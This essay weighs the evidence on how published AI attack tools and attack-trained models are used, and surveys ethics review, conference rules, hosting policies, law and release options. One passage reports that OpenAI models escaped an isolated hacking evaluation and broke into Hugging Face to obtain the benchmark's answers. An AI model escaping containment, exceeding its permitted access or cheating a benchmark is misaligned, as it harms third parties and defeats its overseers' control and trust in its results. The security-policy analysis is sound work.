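Happe and Cito's audit recorded what researchers wrote about misuse but couldn't show what happened after they published. People who release attack tools usually predict that defenders will use them to test their own systems and fix what they find, while critics predict that attackers will gain more. Security researchers had this argument about exploit code and penetration-testing tools long before language models.

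### The older dispute

*Exploit code* is a program that uses a particular flaw to break into a system. When a researcher publishes it, owners can check whether their systems are vulnerable, and the software's maker can no longer dismiss the flaw as theoretical. But attackers can also use it instead of writing their own.

Attackers use published tools. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, cite Cobalt Strike, a product for penetration testers that criminal and state groups adopted. They also describe AsyncRAT, a remote-control program that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2019 and became popular with attackers. They found that Cyberspike, a Chinese company, had repackaged AsyncRAT's files in a commercial testing product.

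AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking intruder, probably one person or a very small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The intruder found login pages exposed to the internet and guessed weak passwords. Once inside the networks, the intruder used free published tools such as Meterpreter, to control machines, and mimikatz, to extract passwords. AWS warns that finding these tools on a network doesn't prove an attack, because so many professional testers use them.

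None of this shows that there would have been fewer attacks if the tools had stayed private. Comparing flaws with and without public exploit code wouldn't settle the question. Attackers probably exploit flaws with public code more often, but that could be true even if publication made no difference, because a flaw that gives full control of a popular product attracts both researchers, who publish exploit code for it, and attackers, who would have written their own.

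The timing of attacks is only weak evidence of whether publishing exploit code caused them. The code, the patch and the news coverage often come out within days of each other, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the patch. Public code also makes attacks easier to recognise, so part of any increase in recorded attacks after publication may be attacks that defenders would otherwise have missed.

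In August 2025, Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, which companies use to manage network traffic and remote access. Attackers were already exploiting the most serious one (SC Media, 2025). People on criminal forums then began discussing a published AI tool that might exploit all three. A simple count would record a serious flaw, a public tool and many attacks, but not that the attacks had started before the forum users took an interest in the tool.

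### Forum talk, downloads and real intrusions

That tool was HexStrike-AI, an open-source program that connects language models to security software. The security company Check Point (2025) saw forum users discuss using it against the Citrix flaws within 12 hours of their disclosure. According to The Hacker News (2025), some claimed to have succeeded and offered apparently vulnerable systems for sale, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

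The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, soon recorded the claims as fact, listing real breaches as a direct result of the tool. Anyone who counts incidents from that database will include one that appears to rest on anonymous boasts.

Villager, which Cyberspike released in July 2025, drew similar attention on even less evidence. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and a model plans the attack and runs the tools. Regalado and Rousseau name no victim. They took Villager's presence on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, as confirmation that attackers were already using such tools, but an upload shows only that somebody had a copy.

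Villager's 10,030 downloads are also hard to interpret. Regalado and Rousseau observed just over 200 downloads every three days, which would add up to only about 3,300 in the 50 days between the release and their report. The rest must have come in faster bursts, which curious researchers or automated copying could easily have caused.

Better evidence comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which reports that a suspected Chinese-linked group used HexStrike-AI and a similar program, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cyber-security platform. Google describes automated scanning and checking for weaknesses, but not a confirmed break-in.

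The FortiGate intruder also used published AI tools. Assured (2026) reports that the intruder was using HexStrike-AI in December 2025 and replaced it with a custom program within eight weeks. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that a server Amazon had linked to the campaign was running CyberStrikeAI, which its developer had put on GitHub in November 2025. Team Cymru also saw traffic between that server and a FortiGate device.

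The clearest case so far is ARTEX, an open-source program that directs a team of AI agents through an intrusion. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised testing, and various attackers were using it by August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August, which would make the adoption even faster.

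The FBI links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals took the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also links the tool to a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. One copy of the alert says the compromise gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customer accounts, but Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, which is the safer reading.

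ARTEX's developer took the code down on 8 October. By then other people had copied and modified it, and in early November researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

| Tool | Weak signs of misuse | Use that investigators observed |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 10,030 downloads; files on VirusTotal | None reported by Regalado and Rousseau |
| HexStrike-AI | Forum users' claims about the Citrix flaws | A suspected Chinese-linked group deployed it against two companies |
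| CyberStrikeAI | 21 internet addresses running it | It was running on a server from the FortiGate campaign |
| ARTEX | Up to 2,000 GitHub stars in ten weeks; 1,600 exposed control panels | Campaigns in many sectors, including data theft in South Korea |

Even the ARTEX case doesn't show how much publication helped attackers. Without ARTEX, the same attackers might have used CyberStrikeAI or built their own tool, as the FortiGate intruder did. But that intruder needed weeks to build a replacement and had a published tool to use in the meantime. A ready-made tool probably matters most to people who couldn't or wouldn't spend weeks building one, and the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations.

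Published research may also have helped the FortiGate intruder. AWS found that the intruder's attack plans refer to academic work on offensive AI agents, and it infers that the intruder follows the literature. But an AI wrote the plans, so the references may have come from the model rather than from the intruder's own reading.

Google found attackers improvising some of what a training recipe would provide. Some were experimenting with a Claude Code add-on that distils more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports from the Chinese site WooYun, so that the model analyses code more like an experienced specialist. Attackers were also testing agents on intentionally vulnerable systems, apparently to make their attacks more reliable before using them. So some attackers want security data and practice machines, although neither example involved training a model.

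### No reported attack with a small trained model

None of these investigations ties an intrusion to a published small model trained for attack. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the FBI reports that attackers mostly connect it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, capable, and rarely refuse requests framed as penetration testing. The Vienna team's teacher model belongs to the same family. Attackers who can already use such a model may see little reason to switch to a 4-billion-parameter one that handles only one step of an intrusion.

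Google's report comes closest to connecting Kanti Labs' small models to attackers. Google found that a suspected state-linked group has used Strix, which appears to be the agent program Kanti Labs trained the models for, but the report doesn't mention those models.

The lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that small attack models add little, because victims often can't tell which model attacked them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by AI agents in which the company couldn't identify the model even from more than 17,000 recorded events. Investigators identified the models behind ARTEX by examining servers that attackers controlled. Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, claims that criminals are moving to private models on their own machines, which would leave outsiders with even less evidence.

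### What defenders have gained

Benefits to defenders are harder to count, since nobody issues an alert when a company finds a weak password and changes it.

Supporters of publication hope that cheap agents will let organisations without security specialists test themselves. The FortiGate campaign suggests a need for such testing, because a basic check would have found the exposed login pages and weak passwords. But free scanners, including Nuclei, which the intruder used, could already do much of that work, so a lack of tools was probably not the main reason the firewalls were open. An agent that runs the tests and explains the results in plain language might reach more organisations than a scanner does, but somebody would still have to start it and change the settings.

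The download counts establish neither benefit nor harm. Honest testers presumably account for some of Villager's downloads and run some of ARTEX's control panels, but nobody has counted these testers or found out how many weaknesses they fixed.

The benefit to researchers is clearer. *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, by the newsletter writer fdaudens, describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When the researchers switched standard security protections back on, these stopped most of the successful attacks. Administrators can use that result as evidence that ordinary hardening still largely works. Open weights help with this kind of research because a hosted model can change or disappear, which makes it impossible to repeat an experiment exactly.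 But many such experiments need only a public benchmark and an ordinary open model.

Published code has also helped defenders find attackers. A server running CyberStrikeAI returns a recognisable banner to anyone who scans it. Team Cymru searched for that banner and found 21 addresses running the program between 20 January and 26 February 2026, though it didn't establish that all of them belonged to attackers. The method fails once an attacker changes the banner or, like the FortiGate intruder, moves to a private tool.

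Defenders can't detect an attack by looking for the model's weights, because a downloaded model runs on the attacker's machine and the victim sees only the commands it issues. The Vienna group's evaluation traces could help defenders learn to recognise those commands, but this has not yet been shown.

### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

The best-documented case of open weights helping a defender is at Hugging Face. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to enter part of the company's production systems, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the security team then wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the intruder had done.

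This meant giving a model large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours work that usually takes days. The attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

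Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried it out after escaping from an isolated evaluation of their hacking ability. They had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were supposed to be solving. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the evaluation, so they were less restricted than the hosted models Hugging Face had tried to use against them.

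This is good evidence that defenders need models they can run themselves, but we can learn much less from it about attack training. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, to read logs. A small model trained to take over Linux machines might be useless for that. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and benefits when people use them, advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

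OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its cyber capabilities. Earlier access might have kept the requests from being blocked, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to an outside provider.

### Building attackers in order to defend

Hugging Face used AI to investigate an attack after it happened. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, want defenders to use AI to carry out attacks on copies of their own systems first. (Zhuo also led Amazon's *Cyber-Zero* and *CTF-Dojo* projects.)

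Their argument starts with the cost of skilled labour. Attackers have had too few experts to tailor an attack to every target, so they have focused on valuable organisations or used crude automated tools on everyone else. Agents can adapt to each target at almost no extra cost, and even a low success rate is profitable when attempts are cheap. Hugging Face similarly wrote after its intrusion that autonomous attack tools make a broad, patient campaign cheaper to run.

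Zhuo and colleagues argue that refusals, output filters and removing dangerous training data won't stop an attacker who controls the model. They conclude that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that defenders need offensive agents to predict those attacks. They call for benchmarks that cover a whole attack, and for agents that learn by training in realistic environments instead of following a fixed program.

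Zhuo and colleagues argue for building offensive agents, but not for giving them to everyone. They treat such an agent as a high-risk artifact and would keep it inside audited, isolated test networks. Its findings would be used to train defensive models, which developers could release. The paper's argument therefore doesn't support publishing ready-to-use attack weights.

The isolation may also be harder to achieve than Zhuo and colleagues suggest. OpenAI considered its evaluation environment highly isolated, with network access only to an internal service for installing software packages. Its models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. A small model is much less likely to do this, but Zhuo and colleagues are calling for offensive agents at the frontier, and an agent that is better at finding weaknesses is also harder to contain.

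They don't address a more serious objection, that attackers can adopt a tool faster than defenders can fix their systems. They do consider whether training will prove too difficult, whether attackers will avoid unreliable agents, and whether AI progress will stall. On unreliable agents, they reply that attackers have historically adopted automation quickly once it cut their costs, even when it worked badly. This strengthens the objection about speed, since attackers would presumably adopt a published or leaked agent just as quickly.

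Zhuo and colleagues expect defenders with the same abilities to patch faster. This would follow if defenders were delayed mainly by having to find weaknesses, but Verizon's patching figures suggest that much of the delay comes after a weakness is known.

The 2026 cases mostly support the objection. Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks, and the FBI reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A criminal can use a new tool the day it appears, but a company has to hear about it, run the tests, find out who is responsible for each problem and fix it without interrupting anyone's work.

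Defenders can move quickly when a flaw is urgent and has a patch. Anvilogic reported that the number of systems exposed to the worst Citrix flaw fell from nearly 28,000 to several thousand within about a week. But attacks had started before the flaw was disclosed, and attackers could still target the systems that remained exposed.

The FortiGate intruder was fast but easy to stop. According to AWS, the intruder largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks and moved on from better-defended networks. Patched software and closed ports were often enough, even if the owner had never run an attack agent. Publishing an agent could help more organisations put these defences in place, but only if they act on its findings, and attackers could use the same agent against those that don't.

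## Who reviews these releases, and under what rules?

Researchers who train an attack model depend on a university, a funder, at least one hosting site and usually a preprint server and a conference. Most of these could delay or change a release, but hardly any of them has to look at a recipe like the Vienna one before it is released.

| Who | When they get involved | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
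| Authors | Throughout | Change any part of the release |
| University ethics board | Before the experiments, if these involve people or personal data | Refuse the study or require changes |
| Funder | When it awards the grant | Attach conditions |
| Preprint server | At upload | Decline the paper, but not the code |
| Conference | After submission | Reject the paper, or press for artifacts to be public |
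| Hosting platform | Usually after a complaint | Remove or restrict its own copy |
| Regulator or court | Usually after release | Order changes, fine or punish |

Only the authors are certain to see the artifacts before the public does.

### Why ethics boards rarely see this work

University ethics boards exist mainly to protect people who take part in research, such as patients in a drug trial. Normann and colleagues had no participants, so their work fell outside a board's scope. The risk is to strangers, whose computers somebody else might later attack using the model.

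In the United States, the federal rules for these boards go further and exclude harm of that kind from review. Under the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Discussing the release of an attack model would therefore be outside an American board's remit, even if the study had human participants.

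Happe and Cito audited 54 attack-agent papers and judged that ethics review did not apply to 44 of them. Nine others could have benefited from a review but reported none, and the last reported a screening that found a full review unnecessary. In four of the nine, agents connected to dedicated test systems over the public internet, where an accident could have hit an unrelated computer. Happe and Cito want ethics boards involved whenever an agent communicates with its target over the public internet. This would help prevent accidents during the research, but a team working in sealed containers would still need no review before publishing.

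Giving ethics boards more power might not help much. USENIX, which runs one of the leading security conferences, warns authors that boards are not expected to understand computer security research well. It doesn't accept a board's approval as a substitute for the authors' own analysis.

A funder can intervene earlier, while the team can still change what it builds. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, have to say whether their results could be misused. The programme's rule for research data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which leaves room to withhold something dangerous. In the Vienna work, Normann and colleagues thank the Vienna Science and Technology Fund for money and Austrian Scientific Computing for computing time, but mention no release conditions from either. A funder reviewing an application also has to judge the risk before anyone knows how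 well the model will work.

### What six security conferences ask for

Conference reviewers are often the first outsiders with the expertise to judge an attack paper. According to Happe and Cito, six leading security conferences reserved the right in 2026 to reject papers that handle ethics badly, but their rules differed a lot.

USENIX's rules were the most demanding. For its 2026 conference, authors had to identify everyone their research might affect, including through its publication. They had to describe the harms they had reduced and those they had not, and explain why they went ahead with the research and why they decided to publish it. According to the guidelines, the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

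They also tell authors not to copy the ethical reasoning of earlier work, because something that used to be acceptable can become wrong when technology changes. This is good advice for the Vienna group, which wrote in 2023 that local models were too weak and kept that remark in its ethics statements after disproving it.

IEEE Euro S&P's *Call for Papers* requires authors to address the possible harms of doing and of publishing the research in the body of the paper. Reviewers may reject a paper that doesn't, whatever its scientific value. NDSS has nearly the same rule, although it makes a separate ethics section optional. IEEE S&P required an ethics section in 2026, but authors who saw no ethical issue could write "None".

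ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires an ethics section only from papers that raise ethical concerns, and refers authors to the 2026 USENIX policy for details. Its Asian sister conference, ASIACCS, is less specific. *Conference Information*, a listing site's copy of the 2026 ASIACCS call, asks authors to clarify ethical and legal concerns about their results, including critical exploits. ASIACCS's 2027 *Call for Papers* lets authors omit the discussion if they believe they have no such concerns.

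| Conference, 2026 rules | Analysis of harm | Mitigations | Misuse by others | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX | Required | Required, with remaining harms listed | Guidelines ask authors to consider it | Due at submission, with explained exceptions |
| IEEE S&P | Section required, but may say "None" | Required for personal data; disclosure expected for vulnerabilities | Not mentioned | Strongly encouraged |
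| IEEE Euro S&P | Required | Authors must "address" harms | Covered only as a harm of publication | Public by default once accepted |
| ACM CCS | Required if the paper raises concerns | Same condition | Through the USENIX guidelines | Due within three days of submission, with explained exceptions |
| NDSS | Required | Authors must "address" harms | Covered only as a harm of publication | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |
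| ACM ASIACCS | Authors clarify any concerns | Authors give evidence of having considered them | Exploits mentioned, misuse not | Expected if the contribution relies on them |

Happe and Cito read none of the six as requiring every paper to discuss misuse. An author who seriously considers the harms of publishing an attack agent can hardly avoid the subject, so this gap is smaller than it sounds. They object more strongly that authors can meet most of the rules by documenting a danger without reducing it. They want conferences to ask what concrete steps prevent the harm and how much harm the authors accept, and to include explicit questions about release conditions and advice to defenders.

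Two of the conferences have moved in opposite directions for 2027. IEEE S&P now says that authors who develop new tools, including new modes of attack, should discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix, although it strongly encourages one and its reviewers still assess ethics. It expects most papers to need little analysis and wants authors to save their effort for new or substantial risks. That is reasonable if somebody recognises the risky papers, but an attack recipe built from textbook weaknesses and ordinary training methods could easily look like routine work.

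Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that researchers have mixed reactions to mandatory sections. Some interviewees warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the section. They also complained that policies differ between conferences and change from year to year.

Machine-learning conferences, where authors might also submit a training recipe, ask a more relevant question. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest, asks whether authors describe safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. Using isolated containers in the laboratory would not answer this question, which is about release. But authors decide for themselves whether their model is high-risk, and they may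 answer "no" with an explanation. NeurIPS asks only for a good-faith effort because it recognises that effective safeguards are hard to provide.

### The pressure to share artifacts

The same conferences want authors to publish their code, data and models so that others can check the results. Euro S&P expects accepted authors to release, under an open-source licence, everything needed to reproduce their work. Its examples of acceptable exceptions are malware samples, protected data about people and proprietary data. An attack model might count as something like malware, but its authors would have to make that argument.

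USENIX and CCS have exceptions that fit training recipes better. In 2026, USENIX allowed authors to withhold material that others could use for attacks before defences were in place. CCS has a similar exception and suggests giving reviewers a partial, synthetic or redacted version. For a recipe, that could mean showing them a few sample traces and keeping the full set private. CCS reviewers may still reject a paper if they can't evaluate its main contribution and aren't convinced by the reason for withholding material.

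Authors may not realise they have this choice. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, a short web page about artifacts, says that failing to share them publicly and permanently leads to immediate rejection, and it mentions no exceptions. The full 2026 call allows exceptions, but if authors gave reviewers an artifact at submission, USENIX would accept the paper only if that artifact stayed public. A team that wanted reviewers to test its weights confidentially therefore had good reason not to submit them.

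The 2027 rules largely fix this. Authors can submit an artifact for review and state that they won't publish it, and USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason. Reviewers could then test an attack model that nobody else can download. But the ethics appendix is now optional, so USENIX only encourages authors to explain why releasing an artifact is safe, while it requires a written explanation for withholding one.

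Material submitted for confidential review can still leak. In January 2026, ACM CCS announced that intruders had broken into HotCRP, the system it uses for submissions, and downloaded about 500 papers and attachments. The intruders did not get author or reviewer names. Conferences usually ask for links to artifacts hosted elsewhere, so a similar break-in wouldn't necessarily expose a set of weights, but it might expose the link to them.

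### The preprint usually comes first

Even careful peer review may come too late to affect a release, because USENIX, both IEEE conferences, NDSS and the 2027 ASIACCS all allow authors to post a preprint while the paper is under review, though NDSS discourages it. Moderators at arXiv, where security researchers post most of their preprints, check that a submission is a scholarly paper on a suitable topic, but they don't review the repository it links to.

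In the second 2026 review cycle at USENIX, authors submitted papers by 5 February. Authors whose papers failed the first round heard on 17 March. The rest could respond to reviewers from 16 April and got a decision on 14 May. If a team put its model online the day after submitting, people could have downloaded it for more than five weeks before the team saw any reviewer's objection, or for about ten weeks if the paper passed the first round. The Vienna project took less than four months to go from its first preprint in March to a version reporting that the models were public.

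If reviewers reject a paper on ethical grounds after the model is released, the authors lose a publication but the model stays public. IEEE S&P makes authors wait a year before resubmitting a rejected paper there, but they can try another conference in the meantime. The threat of rejection deters only authors who consider it before they upload anything.

NDSS, IEEE S&P and ASIACCS tell authors not to advertise their papers widely during review, so that reviewers don't find out who wrote them. None of the calls for papers includes an instruction to keep a high-risk artifact private until reviewers have considered it. Such a rule would delay a team's release by a few months, and reviewers could easily check whether the files were already online. It wouldn't affect teams that never submit to a conference, and a competitive team might choose a conference without the rule.

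Conferences can at least publish reviewers' objections. IEEE S&P publishes each accepted paper with a short note giving the reasons for acceptance and the committee's remaining concerns, and the authors may reply. If reviewers thought a team should have withheld its weights, the next team with a similar model could read why.

### What hosting platforms allow

Unlike a conference, a hosting platform can remove files. GitHub's rules on removal go back to March 2021, when it took down a researcher's working exploit for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Attackers were breaking into Exchange servers around the world at the time. Many security researchers objected to the removal, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub and appeared to be protecting its own product.

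GitHub asked for comments and published a new policy that June. The policy explicitly allows dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. It forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as by delivering malware to victims. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict specific dual-use content to disrupt an attack that uses the site this way, and the content's owner can appeal.

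GitHub's policy protects nearly everything in a training recipe. Someone who downloads an agent once and runs it at home no longer needs GitHub, so even extensive misuse might not meet the test for removal. In the ARTEX case, the developer, rather than GitHub, took the code down.

Hugging Face's 2023 content policy appears stricter than GitHub's. It prohibits content that attempts to transmit or generate code designed to gain unauthorised access to a computer. Read literally, this could cover a model trained to take over machines, although its developers would reply that a penetration tester has permission from the computer's owner. The policy's exemption for security research is less explicit than GitHub's, so much depends on how the company's moderators see a model's purpose. Hugging Face also lets owners require users to request access to a model, which GitHub doesn't offer for public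 repositories.

Normann and colleagues list GitHub and Zenodo as the hosts of their artifacts. Zenodo, a research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, keeps files available for the long term and gives each deposit a permanent identifier. If it withdraws a deposit, it leaves a page explaining why. Long-term storage is good for reproducibility, but it makes Zenodo a poor fit for material that researchers might later regret publishing.

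### Whether a small fine-tune counts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies when somebody makes a model available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. De Gregorio points out that this can include publishing it on Hugging Face. Since August 2025, the Act has placed duties on companies and people who provide *general-purpose* models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become a provider.

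The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines normally treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much computing the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The Vienna training falls far below the substitute threshold. Its reinforcement learning stage ran for 11.5 hours on four H100 processors, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Even at full speed, that stage could not have used more than about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, about 200 times below the threshold. The imitation stage adds to the total, but it would have to be vastly larger than the reinforcement learning stage to reach the threshold.

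Crossing the threshold would bring little safety review. Providers of ordinary models have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though the Act excuses many open models from most of the documentation. Only providers of models with *systemic risk* have to assess and reduce dangers such as large-scale cyber attacks. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but it's less clear how far this exemption covers a model that anyone may download for any purpose.

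De Gregorio argued in 2025 that the exemption for open-source models was ambiguous because most open-weight models come without their training data. But for general-purpose models, Article 53 of the Act refers to public weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and does not require the data. De Gregorio's objection to compute thresholds is more relevant here. He would have regulators look at tested abilities instead, because thresholds can miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train. The Vienna model fits that description well, although a regulator would want much broader evidence than tests on 12 machines before restricting anything.

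### Export controls and laws on hacking tools

Export law treats some security software as a dual-use good. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or change how a program runs. Sending a file abroad electronically counts as an export. It's debatable whether the regulation covers a model trained for privilege escalation, since its output is mostly ordinary commands.

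Export controls usually don't affect a public release. The EU's control list exempts software in the public domain, meaning software available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". American export rules similarly exclude most published software and information.

The exemption may perversely create more legal work for teams that release their weights more cautiously. A team can rely on it when posting weights for everyone, but not when sending the same weights to ten vetted researchers abroad on condition that they don't pass them on. In that case, the team has to check whether it needs a licence.

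Criminal law addresses the worry more directly because it deals with people who supply tools for break-ins. The main international agreement is the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention. Article 6 requires countries to criminalise making or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the person intends it for use in such a crime. The article excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a system. A 2013 EU directive contains a similar offence that also depends on intent.

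National laws differ in what they prohibit. Austria's criminal code, which applies to the Vienna group, covers a program only if it was evidently made or adapted for an offence and the person meant it to be used for one. Austrian law defines intent broadly, though, to include seriously expecting a result and accepting it. Germany's constitutional court held in 2009 that the equivalent German law does not cover a dual-use tool merely because criminals could use it.

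Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a lower bar. Supplying a tool is an offence if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen. A British researcher who writes that misuse is *likely*, not just *possible*, and publishes anyway may have admitted to this belief. Conferences ask authors to be frank about how likely misuse is, so the law could discourage the most candid ethics statements.

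Because these offences depend on the supplier's state of mind, the law can treat identical files differently. Normann and colleagues published their weights for verification and defensive research. Someone who sold the same weights on a criminal forum as a tool for breaking into other people's servers could be committing a crime.

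## What can delayed, partial or gated release achieve?

Almost no one has to review an attack recipe before it is published, so its developers mostly decide what to withhold. They have at least six options between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

| Option | What it prevents | Cost to reproducibility | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Misuse until the release date | Nobody can check the results in the meantime | Another group publishes first, or nobody prepares during the wait |
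| Results without weights | Immediate use by people who can't train a model | Readers must retrain the model to check its score | Someone retrains it from the published code and data |
| No generator or traces | Cheap retraining, including on newer base models | Outsiders can't tell whether test tasks got into the training data | Someone builds another generator |
| Access on request | Casual misuse | Only approved people can check the work | An approved person passes on the files |
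| Restrictive licence | Use by companies that fear a lawsuit | Little | Criminals ignore it |
| Hosted service | Copying and unsupervised use | Outsiders can't inspect the weights, and the model may change | Someone lies about their purpose or takes over an account |

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

The best-known delayed release in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and phishing, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May, August and November, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters, less than half as many as the Vienna privilege-escalation model.

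*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, explains that releasing the model in stages left time between versions to study risks and benefits. OpenAI also shared the model with partner organisations. In August 2019, OpenAI expected to publish the full version within a few months, but said the plan might change depending on what partners found and whether people misused the version already public.

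When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The staged release may have prevented misuse, or the model may never have been very dangerous. There is no way to tell which, because no identical model was released all at once for comparison. OpenAI also acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such a model without its help. CSET reports that several did so in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but later decided against it.

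OpenAI used part of the delay to study how to detect machine-written text. Larger models' output was harder to recognise, but detectors trained on it were more accurate and robust. Access to the larger models therefore helped people building defences, so a delay that applies to them as well as everyone else hinders their work.

MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who applauded the gradual release but questioned the "fanfare" around it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

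Security researchers had more experience with the problem. A week after the announcement, a team at the security company Endgame, which later joined Elastic, responded in Elastic's *Why we release our security research*. The team had already published a "gym" that used reinforcement learning to alter malicious files until malware detectors missed them, an early relative of today's attack-training environments. They had released it with the best defence they knew of, and its practice target only resembled commercial products.

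The Endgame researchers recommended that people with no stake in publication take part in the decision. They accepted that governments could rebuild GPT-2 but didn't want to hand it to "every script kiddie on the internet", meaning unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. They also wanted authors to be able to submit a possibly dangerous model for review. The closest equivalent today is probably USENIX's 2027 rule that lets conference reviewers test an artifact nobody else can download.

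### Withholding weights when training is cheap

Few unskilled attackers could have reproduced GPT-2, so withholding it kept them from using it for some months. Withholding the weights of a small attack model protects much less if the team publishes everything needed to retrain it. In the Vienna project, the training run cost about $121. An outsider would also have to rent the processors and know enough to fix whatever went wrong, which would stop many people who could run a finished model. But a single person who succeeds can upload the retrained weights, and everyone else gets them for free.

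The environment generators are harder to replace because they took months of work. If rebuilding them took one engineer three months at $10,000 a month (an invented figure), it would cost about 250 times as much as the training run.

A team that withholds its traces but publishes its generator adds little protection, because traces are expensive only for someone without a generator. The Vienna project's teacher model, which anyone can download, cost less than half a cent per success on the benchmark. At that price, a thousand successful traces would cost about $5.

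| What the team publishes | Cost of a working agent now | Cost of training a newer base model later |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Free download | About $121 |
| Everything except the weights | About $121 | About $121 |
| Everything except the generator and traces | Free download | Months of work, then about $121 |
| Only the paper | Months of work, then about $121 | About $121 more, once someone has a generator |

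Withholding only the weights and publishing the rest protects least, though it seems the obvious precaution. Withholding only the generator and traces makes the agent much harder to update, but anyone can use the current version immediately. Restricting all three protects most but is the hardest to reconcile with a scientific paper.

This protection is also limited because other groups have already published generators and traces for related tasks, and coding models will probably shorten the months of work needed to recreate the withheld ones. It also can't deny attackers abilities they already have. Gemma 4 31B did well on the Vienna benchmark without any attack training, so withholding the Vienna artifacts would at most have denied attackers the further improvement from that training.

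Withholding the generator also makes the team's results harder to verify, because sceptics can't check whether the practice machines overlap with the test machines. The team could publish a sample of the practice machines and let an independent group inspect the rest. Readers would then have to trust that group, but this is better than trusting only the team that made the claim.

### Access on request and restrictive licences

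A team can give files only to people it has approved, instead of withholding them from everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites medical archives such as UK Biobank, which give data only to vetted users who meet security standards. A security team could do the same with weights or traces, and approved researchers could still check its work.

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each had a 1% chance of leaking the files, a figure chosen only for illustration, sharing them with 10 people would create about a 10% chance of a public copy, and sharing them with 100 would create a 63% chance. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

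The team could put a unique mark in each copy to discourage recipients from sharing it. The mark would help identify who leaked a copy, but it would not undo a leak.

A licence is easy to add but prevents very little misuse. Özcan and colleagues mention the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. A university has fewer legal resources than Meta and would struggle to find out who had broken its licence, let alone sue them. The people most likely to obey are honest users, such as a security company that would otherwise have used the model to test its customers' systems. A licence that forbids commercial use could therefore hinder defenders more than attackers.

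### How OpenAI restricts its cyber models

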